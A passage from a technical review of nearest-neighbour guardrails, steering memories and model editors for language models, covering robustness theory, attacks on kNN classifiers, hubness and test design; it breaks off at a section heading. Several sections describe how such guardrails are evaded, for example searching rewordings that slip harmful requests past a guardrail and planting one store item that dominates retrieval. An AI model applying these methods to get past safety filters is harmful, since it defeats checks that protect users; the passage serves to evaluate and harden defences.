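Jumle also gave each item its own store, but a real assistant would have to keep many memories in one store. Since the key leaves out the experience, "I'm vegetarian" and "I have a tight budget" would get identical keys if the same request for dinner ideas followed both. Jumle's formula for shared stores would then return roughly the average of the two shifts, so each would apply at about half strength, and opposite shifts would cancel.

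Conflicting entries did cause damage in *TASK Memory*. When the store held both the old and the new version of a fact, adding the steering vectors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on revised facts from 70.0% to 41.3%, because each version's vectors steered the model toward that version's answer. After the system retired the old versions and their vectors, accuracy was 96.0%.

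## What theory and attacks show about nearest-neighbour classifiers

Many of the earlier failures began when a query was closer to the wrong entry than to the right one. For a store with two entries, a short formula gives the exact distance a query must move before the wrong entry becomes the nearer one. Researchers have also proved how that distance changes as a store grows, and between 2018 and 2020 they measured it by attacking nearest-neighbour image classifiers. At least one guardrail relies on this work for the claim that lookups resist attack, but the theorems support that claim only under conditions the guardrail doesn't meet.

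### The smallest change that flips a lookup

Suppose the nearest key to a query $x$ is $a$, and a rival key $b$ has a different intervention. A change $\delta$ flips the lookup once the query is at least as close to $b$ as to $a$:

$$\lVert x+\delta-b\rVert^2\le\lVert x+\delta-a\rVert^2.$$

Multiplying out both sides cancels the term $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and leaves

$$2\,\delta\cdot(b-a)\ge\lVert x-b\rVert^2-\lVert x-a\rVert^2.$$

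For a given length of $\delta$, the left side is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction from $a$ to $b$. The shortest change that flips the lookup therefore has length

$$r=\frac{\lVert x-b\rVert^2-\lVert x-a\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert a-b\rVert}.$$

This is the distance from the query to the border halfway between the keys. For example, on a line with the query at $x=0$ and the keys at $a=1$ and $b=-2$, the distance is $(4-1)/(2\cdot 3)=0.5$, which matches the midpoint at $-0.5$.

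A query can match a stored example well and still be very close to a border. In the first section's example, changing the query at 28 degrees by only 0.035 would have selected B's intervention instead of A's. A gate adds another border. If $a$ in the example on the line has a radius of 1.2, moving the query 0.2 away from $a$ closes the gate, so it takes a smaller change to stop the intervention from firing than to select the wrong entry.

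When the store holds more than two entries, a query that crosses the border between $a$ and $b$ may land closest to a third. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, solved this problem for k = 1 by computing the smallest change that would bring the query closest to each entry with a different label. They tested 100 correctly labelled images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The smallest change that altered the label had an average length of 1.491, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.05. Applying the two-key formula to many pairs of entries gives a guaranteed minimum for this length, which averaged 1.370.

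Moving the query straight towards a rival entry usually doesn't find the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. If the query is $x=(0,0)$, its nearest entry is $a=(1,0)$ and the rival is $b=(0,2)$, the border between them is 0.67 away at its closest point and 0.75 away in the direction of $b$. On the MNIST digits, changes found this way averaged 1.851, and an evaluator who relied on them would have overstated the classifier's robustness by 24%.

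Voting among k neighbours makes it much harder to compute the exact smallest change that alters the classification, because the number of combinations of neighbours grows exponentially with k. On a classifier distinguishing the digits 0 and 8, the best attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues needed an average change of 2.494 with k = 1 and 3.786 with k = 9. The guaranteed minimum fell slightly, from 2.268 to 2.183. The larger k may have made the classifier more robust or only made the attack less efficient.

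### Why a margin between vectors doesn't protect the text or image

The formula measures changes to the query, but users and attackers change the text or image from which an encoder computes it. Suppose the encoder $f$ has a known limit $L$ on its sensitivity, so that

$$\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert\le L\,\lVert u-v\rVert$$

for all inputs $u$ and $v$. The input must then change by at least $r/L$ to flip the lookup. If $r$ is 0.5, that minimum is 0.5 for $L=1$ and about 0.02 for $L=26$. Without a known limit, a wide margin between embeddings guarantees nothing about the input.

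Training an encoder to separate classes can increase its sensitivity. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner measured how strongly several networks' activations respond to small changes in MNIST digits. The average was 26 for an ordinary network and 38 for one trained to pull digits of the same class together. These are averages of local sensitivity, so the maximum may be far higher. A nearest-neighbour vote on the second network's activations was the most accurate of those they tested without adversarial training, at 99.4%, but also the easiest to fool. The projection in KCD, the jailbreak detector, has a similar training objective. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) points out that learned distance measures can also separate classes by a wide margin and still be sensitive to small changes in the input.

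Sitawarin and Wagner also built an encoder with $L=1$. Using its first layer and a single neighbour, they could guarantee for 80% of the test digits that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter the label. For changes of up to 1, the share was 36%. At the deepest layer, the guarantee for 0.5 covered only 27% of the digits, because the network had shrunk the distances between classes.

This does not apply directly to prompts, because the smallest possible edit to a text changes a whole character or word, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. An encoder whose output barely changed after such edits would also miss differences that matter.

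### How the number of neighbours affects robustness

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied what happens as a store grows. They define the robustness radius of a classifier $f$ at an input $x$ as the distance to the closest input with a different label:

$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\lVert x-x'\rVert : f(x')\ne f(x)\}.$$

They assume two labels, Euclidean distance, and entries drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs.

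If k stays fixed while the store grows, the radius shrinks towards zero wherever both labels have some chance of being right, because a large store contains small clusters that have the wrong label by chance. (The proof also requires that the data have a density and that each label's probability vary smoothly near the input.) Suppose 5% of the prompts in a region are unsafe, whatever their exact position, and k is 3. Three neighbouring entries are all unsafe with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. A small store will probably have no such cluster near a given query. But once 100,000 separate groups of three lie within a tiny distance of the query, about 12 of them will be entirely unsafe, and a query whose three nearest neighbours are one of those groups gets blocked.

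Tests of average accuracy can easily miss this. In the same region, even a one-neighbour rule's accuracy would settle at 90.5% while its robustness radius shrank to zero. The theorem doesn't apply where every input has one certain label, and small values of k can be robust in that case. But content moderation involves many texts on which reasonable people would disagree.

The radius behaves much better if k grows at least as fast as

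$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $n$ the number of entries. Each vote then includes enough entries for chance clusters to average out, and the robustness radius approaches that of the best possible classifier, which always picks the more probable label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that this growth rate is sufficient and left open whether it is necessary. They also note that such a k is too large to use in practice.

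kNNGuard, the guardrail with 100 stored prompts, shows how large. Its sentence embeddings have 384 coordinates, so the expression gives 420, more than four times the number of entries. kNNGuard uses 13 neighbours. The theorem includes unknown constants, so this is only a rough guide, but the store would need about 3,100 entries before the expression even fell below the size of the store.

Because of this, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri designed a one-neighbour rule that cleans the store first:

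1. For each entry, take a vote among many of its neighbours, and accept the result only if the majority is clear.
2. Mark the entry for keeping if its own label agrees with the result and every entry within a chosen distance $r$ has the same clear result.
3. Keep all the marked entries and as many others as possible, so that no two remaining entries with different labels are within $r$ of each other.
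4. Give each new input the label of its nearest remaining entry.

In a large enough store, this rule has a robustness radius of nearly $r$, but only in regions that have many entries and where one label is clearly more probable throughout. Its cleaning step also needs a fairly large store, because with the paper's experimental settings, a store of 100 entries would require a vote among 113 neighbours.

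The experiments fit these limits. The rule did better than the alternatives on artificial data with two coordinates and on a shellfish dataset with seven measurements per animal. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 coordinates and only 2,000 training images, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. Guardrail stores are more like the digit data, because they have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and often few entries.

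### A guardrail that cites the theory

*RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites this paper for the claim that nearest-neighbour classifiers are more robust, and uses one as part of a guardrail. The guardrail stores about 2,500 collected prompts as last-token activations from LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned for moderation, along with generated vectors for each category of harm. It adds a fixed protective suffix to each new prompt and generates several paraphrases and summaries. It then averages the neighbours' vote over all these versions and combines the average with LlamaGuard's prediction.

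The team tested RigorLLM on 100 harmful requests, adding strings of text that other researchers' attack methods had produced. RigorLLM detected 99% to 100% of the requests, compared with 65% to 79% for LlamaGuard alone. The neighbours' vote clearly made the difference in this test, because RigorLLM detected only 72% to 81% without it but still detected 99% to 100% without LlamaGuard's verdict.

But the theory doesn't explain this success, because RigorLLM doesn't meet its conditions. Yuan and colleagues tried several values of k and kept the one that performed best. LlamaGuard's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so for 2,500 entries the theorem's expression gives a k of about 9,000. Even if the activations varied in only 100 directions, it would give about 1,400, more than half the collected prompts. The generated vectors enlarge the store, but they aren't independent samples of real prompts.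 The theorem also assumes that inputs come from the same distribution as the entries, so it doesn't cover the unseen attack types that KCD handled poorly. And it covers only limited changes to the vector, but an attacker changes the text, and nobody has bounded how much that can change LlamaGuard's activations. For small k, the cited paper suggests that nearest-neighbour classifiers are not robust.

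The attack test contained only harmful prompts, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 100%. RigorLLM doesn't block everything on ordinary prompts, where its F1 was 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, but its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts with similar attack strings attached is unknown. The attack strings were also written to defeat other language models, not to move a prompt away from its neighbours. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to RigorLLM might succeed, and they leave those attacks to future work. The test shows that the vote can correct a language model's errors when a strange suffix causes them, but it doesn't show how hard it is to manipulate the vote itself.

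### Attacks on image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Research on image recognition shows that adapting an attack to a defence can greatly change how well the defence works. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed a defence against images with small, deliberate changes. At every layer of a neural network, the classifier finds the 75 training images with the most similar activations, then adds up their votes. It also computes a credibility score, which is low when the neighbours' labels disagree more than they usually do for normal images.

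The deep nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. One attack reduced the network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.7%, but the deep nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 94.4% of the same images correctly. Under this attack, its accuracy was 80.5% on house numbers and 74.5% on traffic signs. The attack looks for the smallest change that fools the network, so its images end up just across the network's decision boundary. In the early layers, many of their neighbours still had the right label. Against another attack on the network, which made larger changes, the deep nearest-neighbour classifier labelled only 16.8% of the digits correctly.

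Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack aimed at the neighbours themselves, with little success. The next year, Sitawarin and Wagner developed a better one in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019). Accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.8%. With no pixel changed by more than 0.2, the earlier attack reduced it to 88.9% and the new one to 17.4%. Without that limit on each pixel, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero with an average change of 2.16.

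Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 blocked most of the successful attack images, but 28% still passed, and accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 91.2%.

The weakness appeared on three datasets in *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Attacks reduced the deep nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to 6.0% on MNIST, from 90.4% to 10.2% on house numbers, and from 90.3% to 12.9% on pictures of clothing. Pixel changes were limited to 0.25 for MNIST and 0.05 for house numbers.

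In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), Sitawarin and Wagner improved their attack again and tested several defences against both versions. This table from the paper gives the average change needed to fool each classifier on 100 MNIST digits. Larger numbers suggest more robustness.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
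| Nearest neighbours on pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep nearest neighbours, all layers | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep nearest neighbours, one layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Nearest neighbours on combined, compressed layers | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Deep nearest neighbours, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |

For comparison, a standard attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool an ordinary network and 2.83 to fool one with adversarial training, which means training on attack images with their correct labels. Plain nearest neighbours looked more robust than the adversarially trained network under the older attack, but were clearly less robust under the newer one. The fourth classifier looked better than an ordinary network under the older attack and slightly worse under the newer one, though its original developers had designed it for much larger images.

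Most of these classifiers were still harder to fool than an ordinary network. The attack needed a change of 3.39, large enough for a person to notice, to fool the all-layer version and make about 98% of the neighbours vote for the wrong label.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner tested a nearest-neighbour vote on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and found that its benefit depended on the encoder. Adding the vote to an ordinary network reduced the change needed to fool it from 0.21 to 0.14, while adding it to an adversarially trained network raised the change needed from 1.24 to 2.30. They measured these changes with a version of the older attack, so 2.30 is probably too high.

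### Why a missing gradient can mislead an evaluator

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the classifier's error fastest. A vote among neighbours has no useful gradient, because almost any tiny change to the query leaves the same neighbours in place. The result stays the same until the query crosses a border, so an attack that relies on the gradient may fail even if the border is very close. In the example on the line, the border would still be 0.5 from the query if the attack failed.

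*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or unusable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around six of these completely and one partially. In general, attackers can replace the step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation, or use methods that need no gradient.

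They also listed warning signs. For example, a test is suspect if random search finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses, or if allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful. Sitawarin and Wagner saw a similar sign when one of their nearest-neighbour classifiers seemed exceptionally robust to a gradient-based attack. A slower attack that used only the predicted labels fooled it with an average change of about 2.0, far less than the first attack needed. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass all the checks and still appear strong because its gradients are hidden.

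### Newer evaluations

Recent studies suggest that comparing inputs by similarity isn't a weakness in itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (November 2026) tested classifiers that compare an input with their training examples and combine the similarities using learned weights. On three image datasets (clothing, Japanese characters and digits), one such classifier was more robust than adversarially trained networks when the attack could change each pixel only by a limited amount. Which method was more robust depended on the kind of attack and the pair of classes. The images were small and simple, so the result may not carry over to prompts or large photographs.

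Encoders remain a weak point. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) examined encoders that handle several kinds of data. On thermal images, the embeddings of people and background formed separate groups, but small adversarial changes to the images made the groups overlap considerably. Processing the embeddings with a small adversarially trained network kept the groups apart, even when each pixel could change by about 3% of its range. Much of this evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances. However, the similarity between original and altered embeddings also rose after training.

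Embeddings can also change without an attacker. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (April 2026) found that the embeddings of widely used image encoders weren't very robust to common perturbations, and that this hurt the systems built on them. Fine-tuning the encoder to give altered and original images similar embeddings made it more robust without making it less useful. The study didn't cover language models or adversarial changes, so it doesn't show how stable the text embeddings in guardrails are.

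### Entries that match almost everything

A typical query's distance from a border also matters less if one entry is close to nearly every query. In high-dimensional data, a few entries are often among the nearest neighbours of very many queries, while many others hardly ever are. Researchers call this hubness, and the frequent entries hubs. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs are common in many kinds of data. Later work found that they hurt nearest-neighbour methods in speech recognition, recommendation and multimedia search.

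Hubs tend to be close to the centre of the data. Suppose one entry is at the centre and the others are at a distance of 10 from it, in directions at right angles to one another. A new query at distance 10, at right angles to all of them, is $\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$ from each of the others but only 10 from the central entry. The central entry is the nearest unless the query is within 60 degrees of another entry. In two dimensions, a few entries could be within 60 degrees of most queries, but in hundreds of dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle.

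Scaling every vector to length 1 doesn't necessarily solve this. If all the vectors share a common component, as raw activations often do, an entry that points in the average direction has the same advantage. Subtracting the average, as kNNGuard and Jumle's memory do, should reduce that advantage. However, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that methods that rescale the similarities work better than subtracting the average for finding images from text or text from images.

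*HypRAG* (February 2026) measured an extreme case in document search. The researchers ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages and took the ten best matches for each. When they represented each text by the vector of a single special token, 97.45% of the passages never appeared. At least 30% had to be missing, because there were only 69,800 places for 100,000 passages. But the remaining 2,550 passages filled all the places, an average of about 27 each. Averaging over all the tokens also produced severe hubness, and another way of combining them reduced the imbalance by a factor of four. *NeighborRetr* (2025) found a similar pattern in image search, where many images were seldom among the 15 nearest to any text query.

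A bad hub does damage in proportion to how often it is chosen. If a store of 1,000 entries handles 10,000 lookups with k = 1, each entry is chosen ten times on average. A hub chosen in 5% of lookups is used 500 times, so a wrong label or faulty steering vector there causes up to 500 errors instead of about ten. Voting limits the damage from a wrong label, since a hub has only one of the k votes. A tight gate also helps, because a hub can be the nearest entry without being close enough to pass. Systems that apply the single nearest vector without a gate have neither protection.

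Hubs also create coverage gaps that don't show up in a list of the store's contents. An operator may have added good examples of a certain kind of request, but the lookup will rarely return them if a hub is closer to most new requests of that kind.

One common correction lowers the scores of entries that are similar to everything. *MINER* (September 2026), a system that finds rare objects in images, computes

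$$\text{score}(t,i)=2S_{t,i}-\bar S_t-\bar S_i,$$

where $S_{t,i}$ is the similarity between query $t$ and image $i$, $\bar S_t$ is the query's average similarity to its ten nearest images, and $\bar S_i$ is the image's average similarity to its ten nearest queries. For a single query, $\bar S_t$ is the same for every image, so only $\bar S_i$ affects the ranking. Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and an average of 0.78, while a rival has 0.76 and 0.65. Leaving out $\bar S_t$, the hub scores 0.82 and the rival 0.87, so the rival wins.

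*MINER* computes these averages from all the test queries. A guardrail in use doesn't have its future queries, so it would need a sample of past ones, and the correction could become outdated as traffic changes. An operator would also have to reset the gate, because the corrected score is no longer a cosine.

An outsider who can write to a store can corrupt the results of many queries with a single item. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (February 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one planted item ranked first for 84% of test queries. The paper also warns that existing corrections for hubness offer limited protection against deliberately created hubs.

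*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) limits the influence of corrupted entries in another way, by discarding each class's largest and smallest distances from the query before adding up the rest. Suppose a query's distances to five entries of the wrong class are 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where the 0.1 comes from a corrupted entry, and all five distances to the right class are 0.7. The plain averages are 0.64 and 0.70, so the wrong class wins. Without the largest and smallest values, the averages are 0.73 and 0.70, so the right class wins. But the rule would also discard a single genuine close match, which may be the only useful entry when the store has just one example of a rare request.

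## How to test a similarity-based intervention system

A system that looks up its interventions can give a bad answer because the lookup chose the wrong entry or because the right entry had the wrong effect. Testers can't distinguish these faults from the answer alone, but they can by running the same inputs under five conditions.

1. No intervention: the system leaves every input alone.
2. Actual lookup: the system runs as it would in use.
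3. Correct entry: people decide in advance which entry each input needs, if any, and the system applies it.
4. Swapped entry: wherever people chose an entry, the system applies one meant for a different kind of input.
5. Forced gate: the system applies the nearest entry to every input, however distant that entry is.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 inputs, of which 400 need an intervention. The table gives invented numbers of inputs that end well.

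| Condition | 600 inputs that need nothing | 400 inputs that need an intervention | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Actual lookup | 570 | 210 | 780 |
| Correct entry | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Swapped entry | 600 | 60 | 660 |
| Forced gate | 240 | 250 | 490 |

The lookup adds 180 good results, but perfect selection would have added 300, so selection errors lose a net 120. The other 100 inputs end badly even with the correct entry, so only better interventions would improve them.

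Of the 120, 30 come from wrong firings on inputs that needed nothing, and the other 90 from inputs that needed an intervention. Forcing the gate open raises the good results in the second group from 210 to 250, so missed firings account for about 40 of the 90 and wrong entries for about 50. But forcing it open also spoils 330 of the inputs that needed nothing, so removing the gate would be a poor fix. The swapped entries produce 60 good results, which suggests that a fifth of the possible gain doesn't depend on choosing the right entry.

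The 120 is a net figure because a wrong choice sometimes works by luck. Among the 400 inputs, perhaps 190 turn out well with both the lookup's choice and the correct entry, 110 only with the correct entry, and 20 only with the lookup's choice. Selection then causes 140 failures, which are those 110 plus the 30 wrong firings, and prevents 20. Testers need the result for each input, as well as the totals, to find both counts.

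Reviewers should choose the correct entries before they see any results, and they should be able to choose "no suitable entry". Inputs with that label reveal coverage gaps. The correct-entry condition is uninformative for a guardrail that only counts votes, because choosing an entry with the right label gives the right verdict. It is more useful for a guardrail like Class-RAG, whose judging model can overrule its examples, as the flipped-label test showed.

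Published studies have each used only some of these conditions. Wang and colleagues compared their model editor's actual choice of memory with that of an oracle that was always right. Jumle tested a steering memory under four conditions: no intervention, its own gate, another item's vectors, and the gate forced open. But each item had its own store, so the lookup never had to choose between competing entries. Combining all five conditions is a proposal and has no published results.

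Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why testers should report the two groups of inputs separately. They trained their editor without the objective that teaches its gate to ignore irrelevant text. After 1,000 corrections to LLaMA-2, this version scored higher than the original on rephrased questions (0.79 versus 0.72) but lower on unrelated questions (0.72 versus 1.00). Someone who tested only rephrased questions would have preferred this version, even though its gate was worse.

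### Holding out whole groups

A random split of one dataset gives test inputs that closely resemble the stored examples, so it rarely reveals distribution shift or a coverage gap. A better method is to remove a whole topic, source, language or range of lengths from the store and test on that, as Fomin did with whole datasets of prompts. Testers should change one property at a time where they can, unlike in kNNGuard's hallucination test, where length and source probably changed together.

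The test category has to be removed completely, from the model's training data as well as the stored examples. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test in which detectors had to flag office memos as an unfamiliar kind of document, even though the model had trained on memos and the detectors' reference examples included them. A detector based on distance to neighbours had an AUROC of 0.634. Another, which measures how the model reacts when some of its attention heads are switched off, scored 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the two detectors scored 0.924 and 0.911.

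That leak made the detectors look bad because they correctly treated memos as familiar. A leak usually makes a guardrail that votes on labels look better, because the leaked examples supply the right labels for similar test prompts. An operator who uses someone else's encoder can remove a topic from the store but not from the encoder's training data. The test then measures how the system handles a gap in the store, and may be a poor guide to how it handles subjects that are also new to the encoder.

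Choosing settings on the test data also inflates the results. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, uses different categories of unfamiliar images for tuning and for the final test. In an earlier version, the unfamiliar categories available for training overlapped with those in the test, which made the task trivial. A lookup system needs four separate sets of data: the entries, examples for choosing settings such as k, examples for setting the threshold, and a final test set.

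The form of the test text matters as well as its subject. Wang and colleagues edited an older model, GPT-J, with 75 corrections about people and things that had emerged since 2019. Their editor scored 0.96 on the corrections themselves but only 0.37 on natural text that didn't follow the corrections' fixed format. GRACE scored 0.97 on the corrections and 0.28 on the natural text, where the unedited model scored 0.21.

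### Paraphrases, reversals and deliberate attacks

For each stored entry, testers can write rewordings that should retrieve it and similarly worded inputs with a different meaning that should not. Suppose a model editor has stored a correction for the question "Which architect designed the library?" The rewording "Who was the library's architect?" should receive the correction, but "Which architect did not want to design the library?" should not. If the rewording has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the entry's key and the altered question has 0.91, any threshold that admits the rewording also admits the altered question.

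Negation is a useful change to test because it can reverse a request while keeping nearly all its words. Changing a name, date or quantity can also work. Testers should count a pair of requests as correct only if the system handles both correctly, because a system that always intervenes would get half of the individual requests right but none of the pairs.

Language models can write rewordings in bulk. For *SCOPE*, a system that rejects requests outside a service's scope, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-14B to write 500 paraphrases of banking questions that were meant to keep the customer's intent. People should check a sample of such paraphrases, because one that changes the meaning can make a correct decision look like an error. Image detectors can be tested in a similar way. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, many did significantly worse when they had to accept familiar objects in blurred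 pictures or unusual styles as well as reject unfamiliar objects.

Testing adversarial inputs requires searching for the worst case. The testers should know the encoder, entries and threshold, and see the distances for every attempt. They can start with harmful requests close to a border between decisions, generate many rewordings, and keep those that change the system's decision without changing what the user is asking for.

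An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each rewording of a request has an independent 2% chance of getting past a guardrail, at least one of 50 rewordings will get past it 64% of the time. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts along with the success rate. Failing to find a rewording that works doesn't prove that the guardrail is safe, since a stronger attack may succeed, as happened with nearest-neighbour image classifiers.

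### Why short distances need their own tests

Errors often become more common as the nearest entry gets further away. To measure this, testers can group inputs by distance and plot each group's error rate. Another invented test of 1,000 inputs might give these results.

| Distance to nearest entry | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
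| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Above 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If the system referred every input with a distance above 0.4 to a person, it would refer 150 inputs and avoid 55 of the 87 errors. Of the remaining 32 errors, 12 had excellent matches. A stricter distance limit can't remove those 12 without also rejecting many of the 588 good results at similar distances.

Errors at short distances can also affect a whole category of inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether dogs could be identified as unfamiliar by their distance from familiar images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its vectors for them overlapped.

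Requests to language models can overlap in the same way. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a detector based on cosine similarity on Llama 2 7B. Its AUROC was 0.996 when the out-of-scope text was of a very different kind, but 0.418 on banking questions, where the service covered 38 kinds of request and 39 others were out of scope. The detector thus tended to rate the out-of-scope banking questions as slightly more familiar than the ones the service could answer.

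A linear classifier trained on examples of out-of-scope requests, using the most informative layer, scored 0.958 on the same banking task. Training such a classifier is a good next step when a lookup confuses two kinds of input. If the classifier can separate new examples of the two kinds, the vectors contain the information needed to tell them apart, and a different distance measure or a learned projection may work. If it can't, changing the encoder or the layer is more promising. Balachandran found that classifiers that used labels scored between 0.87 and 1.00 in 19 clean tests, and that detectors that didn't use labels failed to match them.

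Distance alone has also given very good results, but the choice of test data can explain some of them. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that stores about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags text that doesn't fit among its neighbours in three embedding spaces. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best rival. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the stored ones, while the harmful texts came from a separate dataset, so differences between the sources may have helped the guardrail tell them apart, as in I2P++. The paper also reports 75% fewer unnecessary refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke them. This is better evidence that the guardrail doesn't simply react to style.

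### Abstaining when the neighbours are far away

A system can still use distance to decline inputs that resemble nothing in its store. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every vector to length 1 and calculate

$$r_k(q)=\lVert q-u_{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the kth nearest stored vector to the query $q$. The system treats the input as unfamiliar if $r_k(q)$ exceeds a threshold, which operators usually set so that about 95% of familiar inputs pass. Unlike a share of the vote, $r_k$ grows when all the neighbours are remote. KCD, the jailbreak detector, calculates the same distance to each of its two sets of examples.

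Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a classifier for the 1,000 image categories of ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the rule wrongly accepted an average of 38.5% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 63.2% for a method that fits a normal distribution to each category. The rule's error rate varied widely between datasets: it accepted 15.6% of texture images but 59.2% of the scenes in the Places dataset.

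When the vectors were scaled to length 1, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell by 61 percentage points. Without scaling, familiar images tended to have longer vectors, which increased the distances between them and made them look unfamiliar. The value of k also has to suit the size of the store. The best k was 1,000 with all the training images and 10 with a random 1% of them. The smaller store did almost as well, wrongly accepting 39.2% of unfamiliar images.

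In later evaluations, the rule worked much less well on unfamiliar images that are hard to tell from familiar ones. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, its AUROC on ImageNet was 0.902 for the "far" group of unfamiliar images and 0.711 for the "near" group. The researchers had formed these groups partly by checking which images detectors found difficult, so the gap doesn't prove that similarity caused the difficulty. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the rule, used with a newer image model, had a false-positive rate of 87.4% on one near dataset and 31.9% on a far one. The paper's own method still had a rate of 70.0% on the near dataset.

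When a model editor abstains, it can leave the original answer in place, but a guardrail that abstains still has to pass the prompt, block it or send it to a person. Tests should therefore include what happens after the system abstains, because attackers could easily get past a guardrail that passes every unfamiliar prompt.

### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

An operator who wants to accept 95% of familiar inputs has to estimate the distance threshold from a limited sample. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measures the distance from each stored example to its kth nearest neighbour and, for this target, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances. New inputs, even familiar ones, may be further from the stored examples than those examples are from each other, especially if the encoder was trained on them. Ganguly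 and colleagues reduce a related bias by splitting their harmless examples in two and comparing one half with the other.

Conformal calibration uses separate examples and corrects for the size of the sample. For $M$ calibration scores and a target error rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the score with rank

$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a target of 5%, this is the 95th smallest. If the next familiar input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a wrong rejection is 5%, or less if some scores are equal.

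The correction matters most in small samples. With 20 scores, the ordinary rule sets the threshold at the 19th smallest, and the next familiar input has a 2 in 21 (9.5%) chance of scoring above it. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest, which lowers the chance to 1 in 21 (4.8%). With fewer than 19 scores, even the highest is too low to guarantee a chance of at most 5%.

The calibration inputs determine whether the guarantee covers missed firings or wrong ones, as with the gates of steering memories. If the two groups of inputs overlap, one threshold may not be able to meet a target for both kinds of error.

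The guaranteed 5% rate of wrong rejections is an average over possible calibration samples, so a particular threshold can do worse. With 99 calibration scores, about one threshold in ten wrongly rejects more than 8% of familiar inputs. The rate is also an average over all requests. If 90% of requests are in English and the system wrongly rejects 2% of them, it can wrongly reject 32% of the rest and still average 5%. Operators with enough data can calibrate each language or type of request separately.

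The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input would not change the joint probability of their scores. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If users start sending longer prompts that are further from every stored entry, a new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores, and a 5% rate can become 50%. SALLIE's calibration failed in a similar way when harmless images came from new datasets.

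Using the calibration inputs to build the system can also break exchangeability. Jumle apparently set the gate's threshold on the same generic prompts that determined how the system rescaled its activations. The effect may have been small because the gate rarely opened on unrelated prompts, but setting the threshold on separate prompts would avoid the problem.

### How much a clean test shows about rare errors

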